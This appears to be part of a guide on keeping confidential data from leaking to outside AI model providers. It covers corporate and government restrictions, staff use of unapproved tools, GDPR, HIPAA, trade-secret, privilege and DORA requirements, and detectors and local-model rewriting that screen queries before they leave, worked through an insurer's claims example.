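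The chip maker Nvidia reportedly chooses models by task. According to *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車！限制Claude碰敏感業務 Palantir、國防巨頭也出手* (黃, 2026), its staff may use Anthropic's Claude Fable for less sensitive work such as open-source software, while important internal work such as monitoring its supply chain is done with Nvidia's own Nemotron models. This resembles the decision table above, with Nvidia's own models in the column for the most sensitive classes.

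Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence and government consultancy, reportedly decides which data may leave based on who owns it. It has barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial models on work that involves clients' proprietary security software. The code belongs to the client, so a consultant who sent it out would be risking someone else's property.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies, wanted an "irrevocable" promise of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software. Accounts differ on the outcome. Reuters says Palantir pressed for the guarantee, while a Hong Kong newspaper's summary of the same story, 信報財經新聞's *輝達及Palantir等據報限制使用最先進AI模型*, says Anthropic agreed to it for all its models.

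Two chief executives had warned about the same risk in July. One of them, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, argued that companies pay for AI twice, in money and in the knowledge they must reveal to make it useful. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* summarises his essay. He says this knowledge leaks through "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, above all, the corrections they make when a model is wrong. His concern is a form of the aggregation problem, because one correction reveals little but thousands could show a provider how an insurer prices risk. He wants companies to draw a trust boundary around their data that even this exhaust cannot cross without consent.

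Palantir's Alex Karp made a similar case on CNBC, accusing the leading labs of extracting the data and processes that give their customers a competitive advantage. Both men have a commercial interest in this argument. Nolan (2026) points out in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are quietly mining* that Microsoft offers the kind of private cloud environment Nadella recommends, and that Palantir's main pitch is that customers can use any model without exposing what makes them valuable.

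OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they do not train models on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. If this is true, it answers much of Nadella's argument, because correcting a model in one conversation doesn't change the model that other customers use. Part of the argument remains, because both labs still collect metadata, which is information about how customers use a service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* found little public detail about what this information includes. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects. Security experts told Forlini that the labs may be able to learn how customers operate without training directly on their data.

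None of these reports documents a case in which a lab used a customer's secrets to compete with it. The companies are acting on a possibility they cannot rule out. That caution is reasonable for their most valuable data, but applying it to all their data would be expensive.

### What governments tell their staff

Pakistan's government told its officials in September 2026 not to put confidential documents into public AI tools. 商傳媒's *防資料外洩 巴基斯坦禁公務員AI輸入敏感數據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the ban covers official emails, source code and citizens' personal data. Officials may use only tools that their own departments have approved, and must first remove names and other sensitive details. Anyone who leaks confidential information by accident must tell the security team at once.

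The rule is easy to understand, and its requirement to report mistakes is valuable because the security team can then change a password or ask a provider to delete a file. Its ban on all source code is broader than Nvidia's reported rule, which lets an outside model work on open-source software.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, took a different approach in a checklist for employers in March 2025. According to RTHK's *Privacy watchdog issues AI guidelines for employees* (2025), organisations must specify which AI tools staff may use and for which tasks, such as drafting documents or summarising information. A list of tasks is easier to follow than a list of data classes, but it can't replace one, because the same task, such as summarising, could involve a press release or a whistleblower's statement.

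The Chinese guidance combines the two ideas. 京报网 says that a state body should set red lines for AI use and then control other uses according to the grade of the data, rather than simply allow or ban AI. In its second case, a researcher writing a report uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI application for convenience. This leaked secret information, and his institute punished him severely.

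### When staff go around the rules

A rule protects data only if people follow it, and many employees use AI tools their employers have not approved. The most detailed figures come from Harmonic Security, which sells software to stop data leaking through AI tools and so benefits from alarming numbers. Its data also come from organisations that already use its products.

Harmonic examined a million prompts and 20,000 files that staff sent to 300 AI tools between April and June 2025. Harmonic classed 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files as sensitive, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots*. About a quarter of the sensitive prompts went through the free version of ChatGPT, and another 15% went through free Gemini accounts.

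A larger Harmonic study covered 22.4 million prompts to six AI applications during 2025 and found sensitive company data in 579,000 of them, or 2.6%. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* reports that code made up 30% of these exposures, legal discussion 22.3% and material on mergers and acquisitions 12.6%. Staff used personal or free accounts for 17% of the exposures. The employer has no record of what they send through such accounts, and the provider may train on it. The two studies covered different tools, so the lower overall rate doesn't show that staff became more careful.

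The high rate for files suggests that attachments need stricter checks than typed questions. Michael Marriott, a Harmonic vice president, said that staff had shared most of the sensitive data inadvertently, when they gave a model unstructured documents. For example, a person who uploads a 40-page report to get a summary may not remember that it contains a salary table.

Staff may not know that they are using AI. Harmonic found people entering legal strategy, client data and code into Canva, Grammarly and other products with built-in language models. Company systems often did not flag these as AI tools. The decision table should therefore apply to any service that receives text, whether or not it is labelled as AI.

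A total ban on outside models can move confidential data somewhere less safe. Hong Kong's 2024 rule stopped civil servants from opening WhatsApp on work computers, but they could still use it at work on their own phones. An adjuster who can't use any outside model at work can likewise photograph a letter and ask a free chatbot about it at lunch. The employer would then have no contract with the provider, no log of the query and no say over how long the provider keeps the data.

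Harmonic's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, since they don't compare strict employers with lenient ones. Axios also blames employers that have no AI policy or don't enforce the one they have. Both explanations support giving staff an approved tool good enough that they have little reason to look for another.

### The insurer's decision

The insurer's claims director applies the table to the 10,000 daily queries. The 9,700 harmless ones are public or internal, so they can go through the marketplace to the one provider the insurer has named. The 300 confidential ones stay on the local model, because the insurer has no direct contract with any provider that runs a stronger model. Keeping them there forgoes savings of 2 euros a query, or 600 euros a day. She will review the decision in three months, or sooner if the insurer signs such a contract.

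She also worries that adjusters who find the local model too weak might take confidential queries to personal accounts. If they did so with 5% of these queries, 15 a day, or 5,475 a year, would leave with no protection. So whenever the assistant keeps a query inside, she has it show the adjuster a notice with the reason and a link to a short form for requesting an exception. Her office promises to answer each request within one working day.

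## What the law requires before data goes to an outside provider

The insurer would need more than a signed contract with a provider before it could legally send out its 300 confidential queries. The law sets separate conditions for personal data, health records, trade secrets and lawyers' advice, and a single query can fall under several of them. Financial firms must also follow rules on using outside technology suppliers, even when a query contains nothing confidential.

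### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It places most duties on the controller, which Article 4 defines as whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an insurer sends a claim to an outside model for a summary, the insurer is the controller and the provider is normally its processor.

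Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. It also requires a data-processing agreement, a contract that binds the processor to the controller's instructions. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it uses a subprocessor. If the insurer buys through a marketplace, the marketplace is normally the processor and the company running the model is its subprocessor, so the insurer's authorisation must cover both.

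These roles depend on what each company does, regardless of what the contract calls it. A processor that decides to use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. The clearest case is a provider that trains its next model on customers' prompts for its own benefit. The insurer would then be disclosing claims to another controller, and each company would need a legal ground for its part.

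Safety screening is harder to classify. A provider that keeps flagged prompts for 90 days, as Google does for some models, is partly protecting its own service, which suggests that it is a controller for the stored copies. But the provider can argue that screening is part of the secure service customers pay for. A customer should settle the question in writing before sending health data, because the answer determines who must justify the storage.

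### Legal grounds, minimisation and impact assessments

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. An insurer can often rely on the need to perform its contract with the policyholder. If the claimant is a pedestrian whom the policyholder injured, the insurer has no contract with the claimant, so it might rely on its legitimate interest in handling the claim. The insurer does not normally need a second ground for using a processor that only carries out its instructions.

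Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or necessity for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". Consent is a weak basis for handling claims because a claimant can withdraw it, and may not have given it freely if the insurer would otherwise refuse to pay. The exception for legal claims clearly fits a disputed claim but fits a routine one less well.

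National law can fill the gap or add restrictions. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 permits the use of health data where necessary and proportionate for an insurance policy. In Germany, section 203 of the criminal code makes it an offence for staff of private health, accident and life insurers to reveal clients' secrets without authority. The section lets them share what an outside provider needs for its work, but they must bind the provider to secrecy.

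Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" (the minimisation principle). For a language model, this applies to everything sent in the request. Answering whether a policy covers a broken wrist may require the policy and the diagnosis, but not the claimant's bank details or psychiatric history. An application that attaches the entire file to every question is therefore hard to defend, even if the provider deletes everything immediately.

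The controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35 lists large-scale use of health data as one such case. The GDPR gives no number for "large-scale", but an insurer planning to send 109,500 confidential queries a year should assume that it qualifies. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the insurer must consult its data protection regulator before going ahead.

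### Transfers to the United States

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. These rules can apply even when the data is stored on a server in Frankfurt, because remote access by a separate company in the United States can also count as a transfer.

The simplest legal route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. The Commission adopted one for the United States in 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It covers only American companies that have joined. There were more than 3,700 of them in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). A customer should check that the exact company receiving its data has joined, since a marketplace may have joined when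 the provider behind it has not.

The Framework remains in force, but it faces two legal challenges. The Court of Justice of the EU annulled both of the Framework's predecessors. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, then asked the EU's General Court to annul the current one. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

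The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on 3 September 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* explains that the court considered judicial review after data collection sufficient and found that the Data Protection Review Court provides it. As Verfassungsblog (2026) points out, the court judged the facts as they stood in 2023, so the ruling is narrower than it may look. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, whose notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), confirms that he still seeks to annul the decision he challenged. The appeal was pending in November 2026.

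The other challenge comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make when they join the Framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The privacy group noyb, whose honorary chair Max Schrems brought the cases that ended both earlier agreements, says the Framework's "entire structure" has collapsed. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC.

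The chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects its decision (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). The board did not declare the Framework invalid, but the chair noted in the letter that the decision expressly refers to the limits on removing commissioners that the Supreme Court has now struck down.

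Officials on both sides defend the Framework. Alex Greenstein, who directs it at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November that FTC commissioners remain "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. He added that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and arbitrators have had a chance to resolve it. This shows that little has changed in practice, but it doesn't resolve the objection, which is about whether the president could now stop the FTC from acting.

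Lawyers also dispute whether *Slaughter* undermines the Data Protection Review Court. noyb stresses that this court sits within the executive branch and that its independence comes from an executive order that a president can change. The IAPP opinion article *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* argues that the complaints system survives. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by 19 November.

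If the Framework ended, many companies would turn to standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the Commission that bind the recipient to European standards. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, says *Slaughter* does not affect these clauses because they rely on other institutions for enforcement. But the Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment required companies using the clauses to check whether the destination country's law undermines their protection, so a win for Latombe on surveillance could weaken the clauses too. A European customer can include them in its contract now, to take effect if the Framework ends, but it can avoid the problem altogether only by keeping the data in Europe and out of reach of American companies.

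### When codes replace names

Many organisations replace names with codes before sending text to a model. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation when the information needed to reverse it is kept separately and securely. The Court of Justice considered the effect of such codes in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025).

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. They complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, and the EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

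The Court made three findings, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). A personal opinion relates to its author, so a regulator need not examine its content, purpose or effects to establish this. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later.

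The Court applied a regulation that covers only EU institutions, but the regulation is closely modelled on the GDPR (A&O Shearman, *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*), so lawyers expect the same reasoning to apply to companies.

Suppose the insurer replaces a claimant's name with "Person 4821" and keeps the table that links the two. The query is still personal data for the insurer, because it can look up the name. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) stresses that EU law still applies to a controller that discloses pseudonymised data. The insurer therefore needs a legal ground, and it must tell claimants which companies, or kinds of company, receive their data.

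Whether the query is personal data for the provider depends on the provider's role. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. But the Austrian law firm E+H explains that when the recipient is a processor, the data may be assessed from the controller's viewpoint. A provider that answers "Person 4821" queries on the insurer's instructions would then be handling personal data even if it could not identify anyone. The insurer should assume that this applies and have a data-processing agreement and a lawful mechanism for any transfer abroad.

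An independent recipient may be in a different position. In E+H's example, a hospital sends coded records to a research institute. The records may be anonymous for the institute if it decides for itself how to use them and has no reasonably likely way to identify the patients.

This test requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. Few claim queries would meet even that standard, because details such as a rare injury can identify a claimant without a name. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EDPB's draft gives less weight to a purely contractual ban, so a provider's promise not to look at the data may not help much.

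Under the draft, coded text can be personal data for a closely supervised processor but anonymous for a recipient free to pursue its own aims, which is an odd result. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, defends the draft's approach as a sensible reading of the judgment that keeps it from becoming a "deregulatory escape hatch". Without such a rule, a controller could hand data to a contractor and treat the contractor's work as outside the law. A provider might object that it would have duties towards people it cannot identify. *SRB* was about the duty to inform, so it does not settle that dispute, and the guidelines are not final.

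### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to Article 4 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the new paragraph, information would not necessarily have been personal data for everyone merely because somebody else could identify the person.

Business federations from 11 countries, including Ireland, Spain and Poland, urged the EU to keep the new definition of personal data, saying that removing it would threaten the package's main simplification goals (D9+ business federations, 2026). The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, opposed the new definition. Wiewiórowski said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

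The member states sided with the regulators. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that a compromise draft from February 2026 removed the revised definition. On 21 October the governments announced their agreed position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

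The European Parliament had not agreed its position by then. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work, also opposes a new definition. The package was still going through the legislative process on 3 December, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The current definition therefore still applies and looks likely to survive. Even the Commission's version would not have released the insurer from its duties, because the insurer holds the table of names.

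### Health data in the United States

Whether HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to a record depends on who holds it as well as what it contains. The law covers health plans, most doctors and hospitals, and clearinghouses that process health transactions, which it calls covered entities. A health insurer is a covered entity, but a company that sells only car or workers' compensation insurance is not, even though its files contain medical reports. State privacy and insurance laws may still restrict what that company does with those reports.

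A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits identifiable health information on a covered entity's behalf is a business associate. The covered entity must sign a business associate agreement with the company before sending it the information. The agreement limits how the company may use the information and requires the company to protect it. For example, a health insurer that uses an outside model to summarise a patient's file needs such an agreement with the model's provider. If the insurer reaches the model through a marketplace, the insurer needs an agreement with the marketplace, and the marketplace needs one with the provider.

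Zero data retention does not remove this requirement, because HIPAA covers a company that receives the information even if the company later deletes it. HIPAA has a narrow exception for mere carriers, such as the postal service or a phone company, but a provider that runs a model on the text does more than carry it. The US health department has said that even a cloud company storing encrypted records without the key is a business associate.

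Even with the agreement, a health insurer may send information only for a purpose HIPAA permits, such as deciding whether to pay a claim, and must normally limit it to the minimum necessary. The insurer should also check which of the provider's products the agreement covers, since it may include the API but exclude the chat app or web search.

The insurer needs no agreement if it first de-identifies the record by one of two methods that HIPAA recognises. It can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, account numbers and most dates more specific than a year. The second method is valid only if the insurer doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. A letter that calls the patient "Person 4821" but gives the date of an operation doesn't meet the requirements of the second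 method.

HIPAA also lets the insurer attach a code to find the patient again, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the insurer keeps the key secret. A coded record that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard can therefore go to an American provider without a business associate agreement. Under the EDPB's draft, the same record would probably remain personal data when held by a European insurer's processor.

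### Trade secrets

A company's pricing formula or settlement limits can be a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects such information only if it has economic value because others do not know it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances".

Neither law requires perfect secrecy. A company can share a formula with a supplier that has agreed to keep it confidential, but sharing it with someone who has no such duty can end the protection, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984. When an employee types a secret into a model, the choice of account therefore matters most, because the provider may have a duty of confidentiality under one account but not another.

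An actuary who pastes the formula into a free chatbot may be accepting terms that let the provider train on it or show it to human reviewers. If the insurer later accuses a rival of stealing the formula, the rival could argue that the insurer had given it away. The insurer could reply that the formula never became public and that one employee broke a rule the company normally enforced. That reply is much stronger if the insurer can produce its written policy, training records and evidence that it blocked free chatbot accounts.

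With a business account, the insurer has a better case if the contract imposes a duty of confidentiality, bars training and limits who may see prompts. A promise not to train is not enough on its own, because it doesn't prevent staff from reading the text or passing it to others. The insurer should also restrict the formula to employees who need it, since a court will consider the insurer's internal precautions as well.

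The statutes do not specify whether entering a secret into a model counts as disclosing it when no person reads the text. Owners can argue that automated processing under a confidentiality clause is no different from storing a file in the cloud. Their opponents can point to any right the provider keeps to inspect or reuse prompts. If the secret belongs to a business partner, the partner's confidentiality agreement may forbid sending it to any outside company.

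### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. If the client shares the advice with an outsider, a court may find that the client has given up the privilege, and an opponent could then read the advice. Lawyers also have a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential, whether or not it is privileged.

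The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says that a lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a "self-learning" tool, one that might reproduce it in later answers to other people. The client has to understand the particular risk, so a standard sentence in the firm's engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also says that lawyers should read a tool's terms and privacy policy or consult someone who understands them. It is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

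Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, himself used Anthropic's Claude to prepare material about his defence, and later shared it with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could see the material. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' text and disclose it to the authorities. He also ruled that sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

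Rakoff also held that the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. He suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had told him to use Claude, since it might then have functioned as their agent.

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan took a different view of AI tools that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT exchanges. The judge treated the program as a tool, not as a person to whom she had disclosed her thoughts. The two rulings are partly compatible, because she was acting as her own lawyer and work-product protection is harder to lose than privilege. Neither ruling binds other courts.

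Critics of *Heppner* can argue that clients keep their privilege when they use email and cloud storage, even though the providers of those services may also have to give data to the authorities. A business contract that promises confidentiality and bars the provider from training on the client's data would give a client a better argument than Heppner had. That argument could still fail, so a company that wants to analyse legal advice with an outside model should have its lawyers choose the tool and direct the work.

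Privilege in Europe depends largely on national law, and some countries do not protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers. In its 2010 *Akzo Nobel* ruling, the Court of Justice also excluded such advice from privilege in EU competition investigations. An insurer that operates in several countries should follow the strictest privilege rules among the courts likely to hear a dispute.

### DORA and outside technology suppliers

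The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its purpose is to keep them running when their technology fails, and it makes them responsible for the risks of using outside suppliers. It covers digital and data services that a firm receives on a continuing basis, a definition broad enough to include regular access to a language model.

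Before signing, the firm must assess the supplier and consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one company. It must then record the contract in a register that its regulator can inspect. Article 30 requires the contract to state where the supplier will process and store data, how it will protect them and how the firm can recover them if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier must also help with incidents and cooperate with regulators.

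DORA adds stricter duties when a service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services to customers or its compliance with the law. The contract must then give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. Paying claims is important to an insurer, but whether the assistant supports that function in DORA's sense is a matter of judgement. The insurer can argue that it does not if adjusters could work without it for a week, but not if claims would pile up unpaid.

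European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm that uses a listed supplier must still meet its own duties.

### One claim file

The insurer's lawyers test these rules on the file of a driver who injured her back in a collision. An adjuster wants to ask the outside model whether her policy covers six months of physiotherapy. The file contains the policy, a 12-page medical report, her bank details and a letter in which the insurer's outside lawyer estimates its chances in court. The application would also attach the company's settlement limit.

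| Part of the payload | Main legal issue | May it go? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy wording | DORA | Yes, under a contract that meets DORA |
| Name and bank details | GDPR minimisation | No, because the question doesn't require them |
| Medical report | GDPR rules on health data | Only the relevant passages, once the conditions below are met |
| Insurer's lawyer's letter | Privilege | No, unless the lawyer approves and directs the use |
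| Settlement limit | Trade secrets | No, because the question doesn't require it |

The medical report takes the most work. The insurer has to identify an exception under Article 9 and any further conditions in national law, complete an impact assessment and sign a data-processing agreement that covers every company in the chain. If the provider is American, it must also either belong to the Framework or be bound by standard contractual clauses. The insurer must tell claimants about such recipients in its privacy notice. The application can then replace the driver's name with a code and send the two pages on the back injury, but the insurer still treats those pages as personal data.

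The application does not send the lawyer's letter to the outside provider because it does not help answer a question about coverage, and disclosing it could reveal the insurer's weakest arguments to the driver. The insurer has no privilege in a letter from its opponent, so the application could send the relevant parts of a letter from the driver's own lawyer on the same conditions as the medical report.

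A US health insurer with the same medical report would have to sign a business associate agreement or de-identify the pages first. A US car insurer would not need the agreement under HIPAA but would have to check state law.

The lawyers also find that nobody has entered the marketplace's contract in the DORA register or checked it against Article 30, even though the 9,700 harmless queries already go there. They give the claims director a month to do both, and the confidential queries remain on the local model.

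## Detecting and rewriting confidential content before a query leaves

To keep confidential queries on its own servers, the insurer must check each payload before it crosses the trust boundary. Staff cannot sort 10,000 queries a day by hand, so the check has to be automatic.

The check has to run inside the trusted environment, because a cloud detection service would receive the text the insurer wants to keep inside. It has to cover the finished payload and run again on every follow-up question. If the detector crashes or cannot read a blurred scan, the application should treat the payload as unlabelled and keep it inside.

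### Four possible decisions

Once the check has run, the application can:

- send the payload unchanged, if the destination may receive everything in it
- rewrite it, if the outside model can help without the private details
- answer with the local model, if the private details are essential or the rewriting fails
- refuse, if no available model should receive the payload, for example because it contains a password

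A rewritten payload has to pass the check again before it leaves, because rewriting often misses something.

### How software recognises confidential text

The easiest way to identify confidential content is to use a label it already has. A doctor's letter from the claims system, for example, already has a data class, so the application doesn't need to analyse the text. But labels are lost when an adjuster copies a paragraph into the chat window or a local model summarises a file. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording where each item in a payload came from. Its system, PrivScope, is a filter for AI assistants that store personal information. It sends stored information only if the user's current request depends on it, and it keeps any item of unknown origin on the user's device.

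Pattern matching finds text with a fixed form. An international bank account number, for example, starts with a country code and two check digits, so a program can recognise one and test whether its digits are consistent. The program can also compare the payload with the organisation's own records, such as a list of claimants' names. These methods are fast and predictable, but they miss a sentence like "she started drinking again after the accident", which contains no name or number.

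Model-based detectors can catch some of these sentences. Some detectors are small models trained to mark names, places and organisations, while others are language models that classify a whole text. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that many researchers use as a baseline, combines fixed patterns with a model that finds names.

Language models make many mistakes at this task too. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) used several models to sort people's ChatGPT conversations into sensitive categories and compared the results with earlier labels. GPT-4o-mini found 54% of the conversations about job, visa and other applications. GPT-4-turbo found only 55%, even though it had produced the earlier labels, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

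Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, built a detector for personal facts that people reveal about themselves, such as a job or a pregnancy. After tuning, it scored 72.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of disclosures the detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

It makes sense to run the fastest methods first. PrivScope looks for exact matches with the user's stored profile, then for fixed patterns, and then runs a language parser on the remaining text. These steps take less than 2% of its processing time. The whole process takes roughly three seconds on a laptop, most of it spent running a local model that determines which items the outside model needs and how precisely to state them.

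### The insurer's detector

Suppose the insurer's detector catches 95% of the 300 confidential queries and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,700. Each day it catches 285 confidential queries, misses 15 and raises 194 false alarms. Only about 60% of its 479 flags are right, because there are about 32 times as many harmless queries as confidential ones. Reviewing every flag for one minute would take about eight hours a day.

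Most detectors give each payload a score, and the insurer can choose how high the score must be to raise a flag. The choice might look like this:

| Setting | Confidential queries caught | Harmless queries flagged | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85% | 1% | 45 | 97 | 72% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 15 | 194 | 60% |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 3 | 970 | 23% |

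Keeping a query inside forgoes the 2 euros that the outside model would have saved. Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one keeps 127 more queries inside, 30 of them confidential, which costs about 8 euros per confidential query. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one keeps another 788 inside, only 12 of them confidential, which costs about 131 euros per confidential query.

For a query that a provider stores for 30 days, the insurer's expected loss is about 41 euros if exposure would cost 5,000 euros. The middle setting is then worth its cost, but the strict one is not. If exposure would cost 500,000 euros, the expected loss is about 4,100 euros and the strict setting costs little by comparison. The insurer can therefore use the strict setting for its fraud team and the middle one elsewhere.

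Labels reduce the number of misses. If labels on attached documents identify 240 of the 300 confidential queries, the detector has to find only the other 60, and at the same 95% detection rate it misses three a day instead of 15. Its success rate on those 60 would probably be lower, because in those queries someone pasted or typed confidential text without a label.

The insurer also has to test whether its detector really catches 95%. At the middle setting, 9,521 queries pass the check each day and 15 of them are confidential, so a reviewer would have to read about 635 to find one that the detector missed. It is quicker to write several hundred realistic queries about invented claimants, run them through the detector and count how many it misses. Staff who handle real claims should write them, because engineers tend to write the kinds of query the detector already catches.

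### One query in three forms

Once the detector finds confidential text, the application can remove it, replace it with reversible placeholders, or have a local model rewrite the whole query. The table shows an invented query to the insurer's assistant and what the outside model would receive in each case.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Marta Kowalska, 38, a bus driver in Ghent, tore a ligament in her left knee on 3 March when a van hit her bus. Her policy covers physiotherapy for six months after an accident. Dr Peeters wants it to continue until 15 October. Write to her explaining what we will pay for. |
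| Redacted | [removed], 38, a bus driver in [removed], tore a ligament in her left knee on [removed] when a van hit her bus. Her policy covers physiotherapy for six months after an accident. [removed] wants it to continue until [removed]. Write to her explaining what we will pay for. |
| Placeholders | Person A, 38, a bus driver in City A, tore a ligament in her left knee on Date A when a van hit her bus. Her policy covers physiotherapy for six months after an accident. Person B wants it to continue until Date B. Write to her explaining what we will pay for. |
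| Rewritten | Write a polite letter from an insurer to an injured customer. The policy covers physiotherapy for six months, but the doctor recommends about six weeks more. Explain which part the insurer will pay for, and leave gaps for names and dates. |

Redaction is simple, but it removes information the outside model needs. For example, if names and dates are redacted from a request for a letter about a treatment, the model cannot determine whether the treatment runs past a six-month limit, and the letter it writes will lack those names and dates.

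With placeholders, the application keeps a private table that links "Person A" to Marta Kowalska and puts the real names back into the answer. An outside model may drop or alter a placeholder, so the application should check them all before restoring anything, as the system in *PromptGraph* (2026) does. Placeholders also hide how far apart the dates are, so the application could instead move both dates by the same number of days, which would hide when the accident happened but preserve the interval. Even with placeholders, the query remains personal data in the insurer's hands.

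Rewriting reveals the least here. The local model calculates that six months end on 3 September, six weeks before 15 October, and sends the outside model only a request for a letter. When the draft comes back, the local model adds the names and dates. But it has to interpret the case well enough to write the right request, and any error in its calculation would carry over into the letter, however well written.

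### Privacy-conscious delegation

In the PAPILLON paper, Li and colleagues coined the term "privacy-conscious delegation" for using a trusted local model to get help from a stronger, untrusted one while revealing as little as possible. In their system, also called PAPILLON, the local model writes a new prompt without the private details, then combines the outside model's answer with the original query. They used a program to try many versions of the local model's instructions and keep the ones that worked best, without retraining the model.

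PAPILLON was tested on 237 real ChatGPT queries containing private details such as names and employers. The local model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and the outside model was GPT-4o-mini. Another language model judged PAPILLON's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer for 85.5% of the queries. The outside model received 7.5% of the private details.

Leakage depended heavily on the choice of local model. With a Llama model about an eighth of the size, 39.3% of the details leaked. Mistral-Small, a larger model, hid people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names. PAPILLON could also send a query that didn't match the user's request. In one case, a user wanted help rewriting an email, but the local model sent the outside model a question about cost-effective transport.

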